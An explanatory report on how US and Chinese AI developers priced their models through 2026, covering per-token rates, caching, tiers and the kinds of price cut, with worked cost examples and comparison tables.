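# US AI price cuts and Chinese competition in 2026

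## How AI models are priced and what was reported in August 2026

On 30 August 2026 the Singapore newspaper The Business Times reported that Chinese competition was forcing US developers of artificial intelligence (AI) to lower their prices. Liu (2026) wrote in *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was cutting the price of its model GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and that of GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had dropped a plan to raise the price of Claude Sonnet 5. Liu also named three recent Chinese models that came close to Claude on a number of tasks and cost less: GLM-5.2 from Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai), Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI and Qwen3.8-Max from Alibaba. Zhipu charged $4.40 for a million tokens of output (a token is a short word or part of one), while Anthropic charged $10 for Sonnet 5.

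Liu's article opens with Li Jianian, an entrepreneur in Los Angeles who had moved some work from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to GLM-5.2 on a local server. Li judged the Chinese model equal to Claude for around 70% of daily work. A video creator in Chengdu considered Claude still better at complex coding and kept finding ways around Anthropic's block on users in China. These are two people's impressions, but Liu also cited usage figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of competing models.

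Little of this was new by the end of August. OpenAI's cuts had taken effect on 30 July, and *Chinese AI drives price competition among US labs* (2026), by the news agency AFP, had reported the same pressure on 10 August. The AFP report, which the Nepalese magazine B360 (2026) carried in full, covered more companies. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) had cut the price of some of its Grok models, and Meta had released a low-cost model, Muse Spark 1.2. Some Chinese companies were moving towards higher prices. DeepSeek, whose V4 Flash topped OpenRouter's usage ranking, had said it planned a "significant increase" in what it charged programmers. The technology analyst Jack Gold hesitated to call this a price war and preferred "price competition". Four days later, Ars Technica used "price war" in the headline of *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026).

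"Forcing" is a claim about cause, but OpenAI said it cut prices because its models had become cheaper to run. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that explanation on the day and added that cheaper Chinese models had increased the pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices. Gold also mentioned pressure from corporate customers' complaints about their bills and from both companies' need to show a profit before they go public, though the need for profit alone is a reason to keep prices up.

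### How a bill is built

A business that builds a model into its own software sends requests to it through an API, an interface between programs, and pays by the token. The developer charges one price for input, the text the customer sends, and a higher price for output, the text the model produces. Both prices are quoted per million tokens. *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), Anthropic's rate card effective 31 August, lists Sonnet 5 at $2/$10, which means $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million of output. Output costs five times as much as input throughout Anthropic's range, and six times as much for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 models.

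Several other rates apply to the same model. The cache-hit price is for input that the model has recently processed and doesn't have to process again. It matters most for agents, which are models that work through a job in many steps and receive much of the same text at each one. OpenAI's *API Pricing* lists cached input for GPT-5.5 at $0.50 per million tokens, against $5 for fresh input, and Anthropic gives the same 90% reduction on Sonnet 5. To put text into the cache, Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price if the text is kept for five minutes and twice the input price if it is kept for an hour. OpenAI set a charge of 1.25 times the input price with GPT-5.6, according to the launch terms that the programmer Willison (2026) quoted. Both companies also halve their prices for batch work, which the customer is willing to wait for (up to 24 hours in OpenAI's case). OpenAI's Fast mode runs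 GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's most powerful model of the summer, up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price.

Suppose a coding assistant built on Sonnet 5 sends the model 200,000 tokens of code and instructions, 150,000 of them already cached from an earlier step, and gets 20,000 tokens back.

| Part of the request | Tokens | Price per million | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 50,000 | $2.00 | $0.10 |
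| Cached input | 150,000 | $0.20 | $0.03 |
| Output | 20,000 | $10.00 | $0.20 |
| Total | 220,000 | | $0.33 |

Without caching, the job would cost $0.60, or $0.30 as a batch job. The mix of input and output also changes how two models compare. On Liu's output prices alone, GLM-5.2 is 56% cheaper than Sonnet 5. But Zhipu's input price of $1.40 (The Next Web, 2026) is much closer to Anthropic's $2, so the uncached job would cost about $0.37 on GLM-5.2, 39% less than on Sonnet 5.

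Even that assumes that both models use the same number of tokens, which they rarely do. One may use more because it reasons at length before answering, or because it fails and starts again. Buyers ultimately care about the cost per task, which is the total bill for finishing one piece of work, and a model with a higher price per token can cost less per task.

These are all list prices, which developers publish. Large customers can negotiate discounts, and developers run promotions. Under Anthropic's rate card, a promotional price applies for a set period and does not change the list price.

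### Subscriptions and cloud platforms

Individuals and many office workers instead pay a monthly fee for a limited amount of use. Digital Today, a Korean news site, cited a Financial Times report that put Zhipu's entry-level plan at about $3 a month, compared with close to $20 for ChatGPT and Claude. A cut in API prices does not necessarily change these fees. According to OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), the company left its subscription prices and quotas alone when it lowered the price of Luna and Terra, but it made the two models use fewer credits, so subscribers got more use for the same money.

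Businesses can also buy the models through the cloud company that already hosts their other software, where prices tend to follow the developer's own. Amazon's cloud division matched OpenAI's price cuts of 80% for Luna and 20% for Terra on the same day, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models* (2026). Anthropic's standard prices for Sonnet 5 are the same on its own API and on the platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, with a surcharge of 10% for keeping processing within a region and 20% on Amazon's cloud for the US government. Comparing resellers therefore saves little on a closed model, meaning one whose developer does not release its parameters.

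### Model tiers

Developers sell models in tiers, from a flagship down to a small, fast model for simple work in bulk. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in three sizes: Sol at $5/$30, Terra at $2.50/$15 and Luna at $1/$6. At the end of August, Anthropic's range was Fable at $10/$50, Opus at $5/$25, Sonnet at $2/$10 and Haiku at $1/$5.

The 80% cut applied to OpenAI's cheapest tier, while Sol stayed at $5/$30. *中国AI把价格打下来，美国巨头一口气降80%* (2026), a summary of a 14 August Financial Times report by the Chinese-language news site 华侨网, repeated one industry insider's description of the US strategy as cutting mid-range prices and keeping top prices unchanged. This fits OpenAI fairly well, except that its deepest cut was at the bottom of the range.

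Tiers also shift over time, which makes price comparisons across generations look dramatic. After the cut, Luna cost $0.20/$1.20, less than a tenth of the $2.50/$15 that OpenAI charged for GPT-5.4, its flagship until April. This saves money for anyone whose work either model can do, but buyers who need the best available model saw no comparable drop. OpenAI said that Luna performed comparably to the leading models of a year earlier at roughly 6% of the cost per task. Martindale (2026) made a similar point in *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* about how much capability buyers could now find in more affordable models.

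### Why open-weight models cap prices

Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, meaning their developers publish the trained parameters and anyone with suitable computers can download and run them. AFP's reporters found a bar in Beijing's technology district that runs DeepSeek V4 Flash for its customers on two Nvidia workstations and pays DeepSeek nothing. Cloud companies can do the same on a larger scale and set their own prices for access. In June, for example, Tencent Cloud halved its prices for MiniMax-M3, an open-weight model that another Chinese company developed, according to Global Times' *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026).

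Competition between hosts of an open-weight model limits what other sellers can charge for similar quality. If a host spends $1 to produce a million tokens and charges $5, a second host can offer the same model at $4, and a third at $3, until the price is not far above the cost of the computing. A closed model of the same quality has to compete with that price, however much its developer spent on training. The developer of the open-weight model faces the same limit. DeepSeek can raise the price on its own API, but customers can then switch to another host of V4 Flash.

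Fortune's *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs. China* (2026) applied the argument to Luna. V4 Flash was one point behind Luna on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, and still cost 60% less per task after OpenAI's cut. Fortune asked why a business would pay more for similar quality. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) warned that the US companies' best models could become expensive niche products.

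The ceiling applies only where quality is similar. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model when it came out in June, scored 51 on the same index, against 56 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 55 for GPT-5.5, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. A customer who needs those extra points has no open-weight substitute. Almost a third of the work would still go to Claude under Li's estimate of 70%.

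Buyers must also be willing and allowed to use the substitute. Airbnb told CNBC that it made "limited" use of Chinese open-weight models and reached them only through US-based providers, according to Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood*. OpenAI and Anthropic had raised concerns about Chinese open models with regulators in Washington, according to The Business Times' *Silicon Valley divided over restricting Chinese AI* (2026), while executives from companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta signed a letter supporting open models. Restrictions on Chinese models would weaken the price ceiling for US customers.

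### Rising flagship prices in spring 2026

The best US models became more expensive in the spring, before the summer cuts. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April at $5/$30, double the price of GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) acknowledged the higher price and argued that the new model was more intelligent and needed far fewer tokens. At double the price per token, a job costs the same only if the model uses half as many tokens.

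In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 at $10/$50, twice the price of Opus 4.8, until then its most capable generally available model. Anthropic presented this as a reduction because Claude Mythos Preview, a model of the same class available only to selected organisations, had cost more than twice as much as Fable 5. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had raised the price of an existing model. GPT-5.4 stayed on sale at $2.50/$15 and Opus 4.8 at $5/$25, so only customers who wanted the newest flagships paid more.

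Chinese prices were falling over the same months. DeepSeek released its V4 model in April at a promotional price, a small fraction of what North American competitors charged. *China's AI competition strategy*, a comment from MERICS, a German research institute on China, described this as part of a wider strategy of selling cheap tokens to win users around the world, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sold the most advanced models at a premium. In late May DeepSeek cut the price of V4-Pro by 75%. An industry insider told Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that DeepSeek's prices were approaching the cost of the electricity alone.

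### Four kinds of price cut

Strictly, a price cut is a lower list price for the same model, such as Luna's drop from $1/$6 to $0.20/$1.20 or Terra's from $2.50/$15 to $2/$12. News reports on the summer of 2026 also apply the term to three other things.

Anthropic had planned to raise the price of Sonnet 5 in September but cancelled the increase in mid-August. Customers kept paying $2/$10, so they avoided an increase but did not get a price cut. The decision is still evidence about competition, because Anthropic would have had little reason to cancel the increase if it had expected customers to accept it.

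A cheaper successor is a new model that costs less than the one it replaces, such as Anthropic's later Fable 5.2, priced at $8/$40, "down from $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1" (*Claude Fable 5.2*). Claude Opus 5, which AFP and Ars Technica both counted among the summer's cheaper offers, is harder to classify. It was better than Opus 4.8, its predecessor in the same tier, but cost the same, at $5/$25. Fable customers could halve their price per token by moving down a tier to Opus 5, which came close to Fable 5 in performance.

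The last is a temporary discount, such as DeepSeek's promotional price for V4 in April. It lowers bills while it lasts, but any gap between Chinese and US prices measured during a promotion may shrink afterward.

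## Published prices: OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI cut the prices of all three GPT-5.6 models in the summer of 2026, one of them only temporarily. Anthropic made less visible changes. It cancelled a price increase on Sonnet 5, released Opus 5 at its predecessor's price and reduced one of the charges for its most expensive model. In the autumn, both companies released new models priced below their own summer models in most tiers. However, their best models cost more at the start of December than their best models had in May.

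### OpenAI's cuts to Luna and Terra

On 26 June, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 prices of $5/$30 for Sol, $2.50/$15 for Terra and $1/$6 for Luna, and gave a small group of partners early access at the US government's request. Everyone else got the models in July at the same prices. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the number in a model's name is its generation, while Sol, Terra and Luna are tiers that carry over between generations. Buyers can therefore follow a tier's price from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.

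The launch already saved some customers money. OpenAI charged half as much for Terra as for GPT-5.5, its flagship since April, though it considered Terra competitive with the older model. Sol replaced GPT-5.5 at the top of the range at the same price of $5/$30.

On 30 July OpenAI lowered Luna to $0.20/$1.20 and Terra to $2/$12, citing lower running costs. Cached input fell by the same percentages, to $0.02 for Luna and $0.20 for Terra. Axios noted that price cuts often come months after a launch, but these came after three weeks. Few customers can have budgeted for Luna at its launch price of $1/$6 in that time, so the 80% cut is better evidence that OpenAI changed its plans than that customers saved on established bills.

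The two cuts were very different in size, so they changed the tiers' relative prices. Sol had cost five times as much as Luna, and from 30 July it cost 25 times as much. Sol's own price did not change, so only customers who needed it for everything saved nothing. OpenAI suggested that programmers could use Sol to plan a change and Luna to write and test the code. If Sol handled a tenth of a job and Luna the rest, a job with a million tokens of input and 100,000 of output cost $2.24 at launch prices and $1.09 after the cut.

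The announcement offered them only Fast mode, which replaced the Priority Processing service. Sol cost $10/$60 in this mode, twice the standard price.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, made the same cuts that day on Bedrock, its service for selling other companies' models. Customers got the lower prices without having to change anything.

### The August discount on Sol

Three weeks later, on 21 August, OpenAI cut Sol's price to $4/$20, which is 20% less for input and a third less for output. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Sol now costs over 20% less*, lists the old and new rates for all three models and puts Sol's cached input at $0.40, down from $0.50. The cost of a job with 200,000 tokens of uncached input and 20,000 of output fell from $1.60 to $1.20.

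OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol*, the model's page for developers, calls the new price promotional and guarantees it at least through 21 November. The discount was therefore temporary, unlike the cuts to Luna and Terra, which had no end date. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) lists the same price and end date. Reuters' *OpenAI Cuts Developer Pricing For Frontier GPT-5.6 Sol Model* (2026) reports that the cut came amid growing competition from Anthropic as well as from Chinese models.

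The discount made Sol cheaper than Anthropic's Opus 5, which cost $5/$25, but only for prompts of up to 272,000 tokens. For longer prompts, OpenAI charged twice as much for input and 1.5 times as much for output, or $8/$30. Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists one rate per recent model for prompts of up to a million tokens. Opus 5 therefore remained cheaper per token for prompts above 272,000 tokens, such as one that might contain a law firm's entire case file.

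### Sonnet 5 and the cancelled increase

Anthropic launched Sonnet 5 in June at an introductory price of $2/$10 and planned to charge $3/$15 from 1 September. On 10 August it added a note to the launch post saying that the introductory price was now permanent, and changed the prices in the rest of the post to match. Anthropic gave no reason in the note. The Stack, a technology news site, asked Anthropic for comment and got no reply before publication.

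A company that spent $10,000 on Sonnet 5 in August paid $10,000 again for the same use in September. Under the original plan, it would have paid $15,000.

The word "cut" fits better for customers who moved to Sonnet 5 from an older model. From its launch, Sonnet 5 was a third cheaper per token than Sonnet 4, 4.5 and 4.6, for which Anthropic had charged $3/$15. The August decision extended that saving beyond the summer.

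Sonnet 5 costs a third less per token than Sonnet 4.6, but the saving on the same text can be smaller because Sonnet 5 may split it into more tokens. Anthropic introduced a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, with Opus 4.7, and warns that it may produce up to 35% more tokens from the same text. At 30% more, a document that came to a million tokens on Sonnet 4.6 comes to 1.3 million on Sonnet 5. Reading it costs $2.60 instead of $3, a saving of 13%. Had the price risen to $3 per million tokens as planned, reading it would have cost $3.90, 30% more than on Sonnet 4.6.

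Sonnet 5 also tends to work for longer. In Artificial Analysis tests reported by The Decoder, an AI news site, it went through about three times as many rounds of work as Sonnet 4.6 on office tasks. Across the firm's Intelligence Index, Sonnet 5 cost $2.29 per task, compared with about $1.20 for Sonnet 4.6 and $1.97 for the larger Opus 4.8. The Sonnet 5 figure is based on the planned price of $3/$15. At $2/$10 it would be about $1.53, less than Opus 4.8 but still more than Sonnet 4.6. Customers who upgraded from Sonnet 4.6 for this kind of work got a better model but paid more overall, despite the lower price per token.

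### Opus 5 and the choice of comparison

Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July at $5/$25, the same price it had charged for every Opus model since Opus 4.5. Verdict, a business news site, reported that the price had not changed from Opus 4.8, the direct predecessor. Whether Opus 5 counts as a price cut depends on which model a customer was using before.

Opus 5's pricing can be called a cut only in comparison with Fable 5, and only for Fable customers who found that Opus 5 could do their work. For them, input, output and cached input cost half as much.

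### Cheaper cached input on Fable 5.1

Anthropic's rate card effective 31 August lists a new top model, Fable 5.1, at the same $10/$50 as Fable 5, but with a cache-hit price of $0.25 per million tokens instead of $1.00. The model went on general sale on 1 September. Axios reported the 75% reduction in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) and expected it to make long-running agents cheaper to operate.

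Consider an agent session with 10 million tokens of new input, 90 million of cached input and 2 million of output.

| Part of the session | Tokens | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 10 million | $100.00 | $100.00 |
| Cached input | 90 million | $90.00 | $22.50 |
| Output | 2 million | $100.00 | $100.00 |
| Total | 102 million | $290.00 | $222.50 |

The bill falls by 23% even though Anthropic's two advertised prices have not changed. The table leaves out the charge for writing to the cache. If the session cached all 10 million new tokens for five minutes at a time, they would cost $12.50 per million instead of $10, adding $25 to both totals.

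How much a customer saves depends on how often the agent rereads earlier material. At each step, an agent normally sends the model everything that has happened so far, plus any new text. If each of *n* steps adds the same amount of text, the model rereads (*n* − 1)/2 tokens for every new one. A 19-step job gives the table's ratio of nine cached tokens to one new token, and a 100-step job gives a ratio close to 50 to one. At that higher ratio, with the same amounts of new input and output as in the table, the customer saves more than half, paying about $324 instead of $695.

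The change saves little on short jobs. Anthropic's pricing page gives the example of a one-hour coding session with 10,000 tokens of new input, 40,000 of cached input and 15,000 of output. At Fable prices, those tokens would cost $0.89 before the change and $0.86 after it. The difference is small because output makes up most of the bill. Someone who asks Fable 5.1 a single question with nothing in the cache saves nothing.

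The new cache-hit price was also half of what Anthropic charged for cache hits on Opus 5, the cheaper model. The session above would cost $145 on Opus 5, which is half its cost on Fable 5 but only 35% less than on Fable 5.1. With 400 million cached tokens instead of 90 million, it would cost $300 on both Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. Customers who had switched to Opus 5 to save money therefore had reason to recalculate if they ran long agent sessions.

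Under the strict definition, this is still a cheaper successor and not a price cut. Fable 5 stayed on the rate card with its cache-hit price of $1.00, and customers had to switch to Fable 5.1 to pay less. Only one rate differed between the two models.

### New models in the autumn

OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, appeared on 3 September as a new tier above Sol. It was priced at $10/$50, the same as Fable 5.1. Astra cost twice as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's list price for input and two thirds more for output. Compared with the promotional price Sol customers were paying that week, it cost two and a half times as much for both.

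OpenAI argued that tasks would cost less with Astra because it needed fewer tokens and retries. Early results from Artificial Analysis, which Willison (2026) quoted on the day of the release, supported this only in part. Astra did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the firm's general index. On the firm's coding index, Astra scored two points higher for about the same total cost, so the saving in tokens roughly offset its higher price.

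The lower tiers became cheaper again on 22 September. OpenAI priced the new GPT-6 Sol at $2/$10 and the new Luna at $0.10/$0.50. Yotta Labs (2026), a technology vendor, described these as half the price of the GPT-5.6 models they replaced. That is correct for Sol compared with the promotional price of $4/$20. Compared with the list price of $5/$30, Sol's price fell by 60% on input and 67% on output. Luna's input price halved and its output price fell by 58%, less than two months after the 80% cut.

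Anthropic also lowered the price of Opus in September. Opus 5.5 cost $4/$20, 20% less than Opus 5, and the cache-hit price fell from $0.50 to $0.20. Unlike Opus 5, released in July, it was a cheaper successor within the same tier. Sonnet 5.5 followed on 28 September at $2/$10, the price Anthropic had made permanent for Sonnet 5.

Anthropic's largest reduction came on 7 October with Haiku 5.5, the successor to the almost year-old Haiku 4.5. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic Haiku 5.5 costs 90% less than 4.5*, reported that the new model cost $0.10/$0.50 for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, down from $1/$5 for the old one. On the same day, Anthropic halved the cache-hit price of Sonnet 5.5 to $0.10. This cut the list price of a model that had already been on sale for nine days, but only for cache hits.

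Haiku 5.5 is more expensive than it first appears. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* that its price rises fivefold, to $0.50/$2.50, above 100,000 tokens, whereas GPT-6 Luna costs the same as Haiku up to that point and rises only to $0.20/$0.75, above 272,000 tokens. Haiku 5.5 also uses Anthropic's newer tokenizer, which splits the same text into more tokens. Willison counted about 25% more for a long prompt, and Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* puts the increase at about 30%. On Anthropic's figure, reading the same text costs 87% less than on Haiku 4.5 for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens and 35% less for longer ones.

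Flagship prices fell in November. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November at $8/$40, 20% below Fable 5.1, with a cache-hit price of $0.20. Later that month, OpenAI also priced its flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, at $8/$40 and cut the flagship cache-hit price from $1.00 to $0.40. It kept GPT-6.2 Sol at $2/$10. The agent session that cost $290 on Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra would cost $178 on Fable 5.2 and $196 on GPT-6.2 Astra if each model used the same number of tokens.

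By late November the two companies' ranges looked very much alike.

| OpenAI model | Price | Anthropic model | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8/$40 | Fable 5.2 | $8/$40 |
| | | Opus 5.5 | $4/$20 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2/$10 | Sonnet 5.5 | $2/$10 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $1/$5 | | |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10/$0.50 | Haiku 5.5 | $0.10/$0.50 |

Terra's price is inferred from OpenAI's rate card of 21 November, which lists the model at $0.50/$2.50 under Flex, a slower service that costs half the standard rate. Haiku's price is for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens.

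Three matching pairs of token prices are unlikely to be a coincidence, though identical token prices do not guarantee identical bills. OpenAI and Anthropic were evidently pricing against each other, which makes it harder to explain the cuts by Chinese competition alone.

### Did the lower prices last?

The summer's reduced prices held into the autumn, and newer models soon undercut most of them. Anthropic still listed Sonnet 5 at $2/$10 on 2 December, three months after the planned increase was due. OpenAI replaced Terra and Luna with models that cost less than their predecessors did after the July cuts.

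The discount on GPT-5.6 Sol was the exception because it always had an end date, which OpenAI later set at 30 November. Unless OpenAI extended the offer again, customers who stayed with GPT-5.6 Sol went back to $5/$30 in December. They could avoid the increase by switching to GPT-6.2 Sol, which cost $2/$10.

One increase was still scheduled. Ultrafast, OpenAI's service for customers who need the quickest answers, costs three times the standard rate for the GPT-6.2 models, rising to six times on 1 March 2027. The Ultrafast price of GPT-6.2 Astra would then go from $24/$120 to $48/$240. OpenAI could still cancel the increase, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 5.

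Flagship prices rose overall, since the November cuts reversed only part of the earlier increases. OpenAI's best model cost $2.50/$15 (input/output) until April, $5/$30 at the start of summer, $10/$50 in September and $8/$40 in late November. Anthropic's best generally available model went from $5/$25 to $10/$50 in June and then to $8/$40 in November. A customer who moved from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra paid 60% more for input and a third more for output. The bill for a job would stay the same if the new model used about 38% fewer input tokens and 25% fewer output tokens.

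Within each existing OpenAI tier, however, list prices fell from July to November. Sol's and Terra's fell by 60% for input and 67% for output, and Luna's fell by 90% for input and 92% for output. OpenAI had added a new tier above these while making them cheaper, much as Anthropic had done when it introduced Fable above Opus in June. The savings went to customers whose work did not need the newest flagship.

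The following table lists the main changes from July to November. Where the old price belongs to a different model, the table names that model.

| Model | Date (2026) | Old price | New price | Kind of cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 24 July | $5/$25 (Opus 4.8) | $5/$25 | None within the tier; half the price of Fable 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 30 July | $1/$6 | $0.20/$1.20 | List-price cut |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30 July | $2.50/$15 | $2/$12 | List-price cut |
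| Sonnet 5 | 10 August | $2/$10 ($3/$15 planned) | $2/$10 | Cancelled increase |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21 August | $5/$30 | $4/$20 | Temporary discount |
| Fable 5.1 | 1 September | $10/$50, cache hits $1.00 (Fable 5) | $10/$50, cache hits $0.25 | Cheaper successor, cached input only |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | $5/$30 (GPT-5.6 Sol, list) | $10/$50 | None; more expensive flagship |
| GPT-6 Sol | 22 September | $5/$30 (GPT-5.6 Sol, list) | $2/$10 | Cheaper successor |
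| GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | $0.20/$1.20 (GPT-5.6 Luna) | $0.10/$0.50 | Cheaper successor |
| Opus 5.5 | September | $5/$25 (Opus 5) | $4/$20 | Cheaper successor |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 7 October | Cache hits $0.20 | Cache hits $0.10 | List-price cut, cached input only |
| Haiku 5.5 | 7 October | $1/$5 (Haiku 4.5) | $0.10/$0.50 up to 100,000 tokens | Cheaper successor |
| Fable 5.2 | 9 November | $10/$50 (Fable 5.1) | $8/$40 | Cheaper successor |
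| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | $10/$50 (GPT-6 Astra) | $8/$40 | Cheaper successor |

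## Published prices: Google, SpaceXAI and Meta

Google halved the price of its middle tier in August 2026, but only until the end of the year, and in December it doubled the price of its best models. SpaceXAI's new Grok models cost more than their predecessor but much less than the Anthropic model that Elon Musk compared them with. Meta competed on price with a new low-cost model.

### Gemini Flash

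Flash is the middle tier of Google's Gemini 3 range, between the smaller Flash-Lite models and the larger Pro models. Google introduced Gemini 3.5 Flash at $1.50/$9 in May, shortly before the tier became cheaper. That was three times the price of Gemini 3 Flash, an older model that Google Cloud still offered as a preview in November.

Gemini 3.6 Flash followed on 21 July at $1.50/$7.50. Its output price was 17% lower than 3.5 Flash's, and its input price was the same. PPC Land, a marketing news site, described this as a price cut for the Flash tier, though 3.6 Flash was a new model. A job with 200,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens would cost 6% less than on 3.5 Flash if both models used the same number of tokens. Google said the new model needed fewer.

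The larger reduction came in mid-August with Gemini 3.7 Flash. Google listed it at $0.75/$3.75 through 31 December and at $1.50/$7.50 from 1 January 2027. Google gave 3.6 Flash the same discount less than a month after launching it. Gemini 3.5 Flash stayed at $1.50/$9, so customers who had not moved to a newer model paid twice as much for input and 2.4 times as much for output.

Gemini 3.8 Flash kept the discounted price when it launched on 2 September, and the price is due to double in January, according to Enterprise DNA's *Google locks Gemini 3.8 Flash pricing through year-end, then doubles it*. In October, Google's price list for developers listed the same price and the same increase.

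| Gemini model | Price | 200,000 tokens in, 20,000 out |
|---|---|---|
| 3 Flash (preview) | $0.50/$3 | $0.16 |
| 3.5 Flash | $1.50/$9 | $0.48 |
| 3.6 Flash at launch | $1.50/$7.50 | $0.45 |
| 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash until 31 December | $0.75/$3.75 | $0.225 |
| 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash from 1 January | $1.50/$7.50 | $0.45 |

The output price for 3 Flash is inferred from its batch rate of $1.50, which is half the standard rate.

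Even with the discount, the job costs about 40% more on 3.8 Flash than on 3 Flash. Customers get a better model for the extra money, but the August prices were not a saving for anyone whose work 3 Flash could already do.

Google Cloud, which sells the models to businesses, gives the discount as a credit worth half the customer's spending on them. The list price of 3.6 Flash never fell below $1.50/$7.50. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had reported that the cost of its core AI responses had fallen by more than 30% since the launch of Gemini 3, according to PPC Land. Lower running costs may have made the discount affordable, but they don't explain why it ends on a fixed date.

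### Flash-Lite became more expensive

On the day it released 3.6 Flash, Google raised the price of its cheapest tier. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite cost $0.30/$2.50, while its predecessor, 3.1 Flash-Lite, cost $0.25/$1.50. The job in the table above would cost $0.11 on the new model and $0.08 on the old one. The price of audio input fell, however, from $0.50 on 3.1 Flash-Lite to $0.30, the new model's price for every kind of input.

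Google reported a large improvement in quality, with the new model scoring 54% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work on a computer's command line, compared with 31% for the old one. The old model stayed on sale at its old price, so nobody had to pay more.

Constellation Research's *Google launches new Gemini model trio, teases Gemini 4* attributed Google's emphasis on efficiency and price at the July launch to open-source models and businesses' complaints about AI budgets. This is an analyst firm's interpretation of Google's motives, and it fits 3.6 Flash better than Flash-Lite.

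Nine days after the launch, OpenAI cut GPT-5.6 Luna to $0.20/$1.20, which was less than Google charged for either Flash-Lite model. Google did not cut its prices in this tier, and in late November it still charged $0.30/$2.50 for 3.5 Flash-Lite, three times the input price and five times the output price of GPT-6 Luna. Cheap open-weight models should put the most pressure on a developer's cheapest tier, so the lack of a cut there is some evidence that Chinese prices were not forcing Google to lower its own.

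### Gemini 4

Google unveiled Gemini 4 Argon, the first flagship of its new generation, on 1 October and opened it to everyone on 13 October. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) presented it that day as Google's latest frontier model. Its introductory price was $2/$10 through 30 November. Google set the same introductory price and end date for Gemini 4 Carbon, its most capable reasoning model, according to EconoTimes' *Google Sets Gemini 4 Carbon API Rates at $4 and $20* (2026), which cited a Google announcement of 10 November.

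Both prices doubled to $4/$20 on 1 December, Faisal (2026) reported that day in *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End*. Cached input rose from $0.10 to $0.20 per million tokens. The batch price, for customers who could wait for their results, also doubled to $2/$10, which was the November price for immediate results.

Gemini 4 made Google's best models cheaper at first but more expensive from December, especially for shorter prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the previous top-tier model on Google's list, cost $2/$12 for prompts of up to 200,000 tokens and $4/$18 for longer ones. Google lists a single rate for Gemini 4 models regardless of prompt length. Argon's introductory price was lower than both 3.1 Pro rates. From December, Argon cost twice as much as 3.1 Pro for input and two thirds more for output on shorter prompts. On longer prompts, the input price was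 the same and the output price was 11% higher.

Argon and Carbon remained cheaper than OpenAI's and Anthropic's flagships, which both cost $8/$40 by late November. Google charged a quarter of that price during the introductory period and half of it afterwards. If each model used the same number of tokens, the long agent session from the previous section would have cost $49 on Argon in November and $98 in December, compared with $178 on Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and $196 on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

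Google released two smaller models in November without an introductory discount. Gemini 4 Hydrogen came out on 12 November at $1.50/$7.50, and Kavukcuoglu (2026) described it in *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* as a "daily driver" for agents. Gemini 4 Neon, the middle model, followed on 18 November at $3/$15, according to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

For the rest of November, Neon cost 50% more than Carbon, the more powerful model. Prices did not follow the order of the tiers until December, when Hydrogen cost the least, Neon was in the middle, and Carbon and Argon cost the most. Customers who chose Carbon in late November for its low price therefore benefited from it for less than two weeks.

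### The increase due in January

In early December, Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing* still listed the Flash increase for 1 January. A business that spends $1,000 a month on 3.8 Flash would then pay $2,000 for the same use. Enterprise DNA advised companies to update their forecasts and the quotes they give clients.

Google could still cancel the increase, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 5's increase three weeks before it was due. But Google went ahead with the December increase on Argon and Carbon, and it launched Hydrogen, the successor to the Flash line, at the price that 3.8 Flash is due to reach. Both decisions suggest that Google regards $1.50/$7.50 as the normal price for this tier.

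TrustList's *Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (2026) says Hydrogen and 3.8 Flash will cost the same per token from January, but this is true only of new input and output. Cached input will cost $0.075 per million tokens on Hydrogen and $0.15 on 3.8 Flash. The same agent session costs $21.75 on 3.8 Flash until the end of December. From 1 January, it will cost $43.50 on 3.8 Flash and $36.75 on Hydrogen, before any storage charges.

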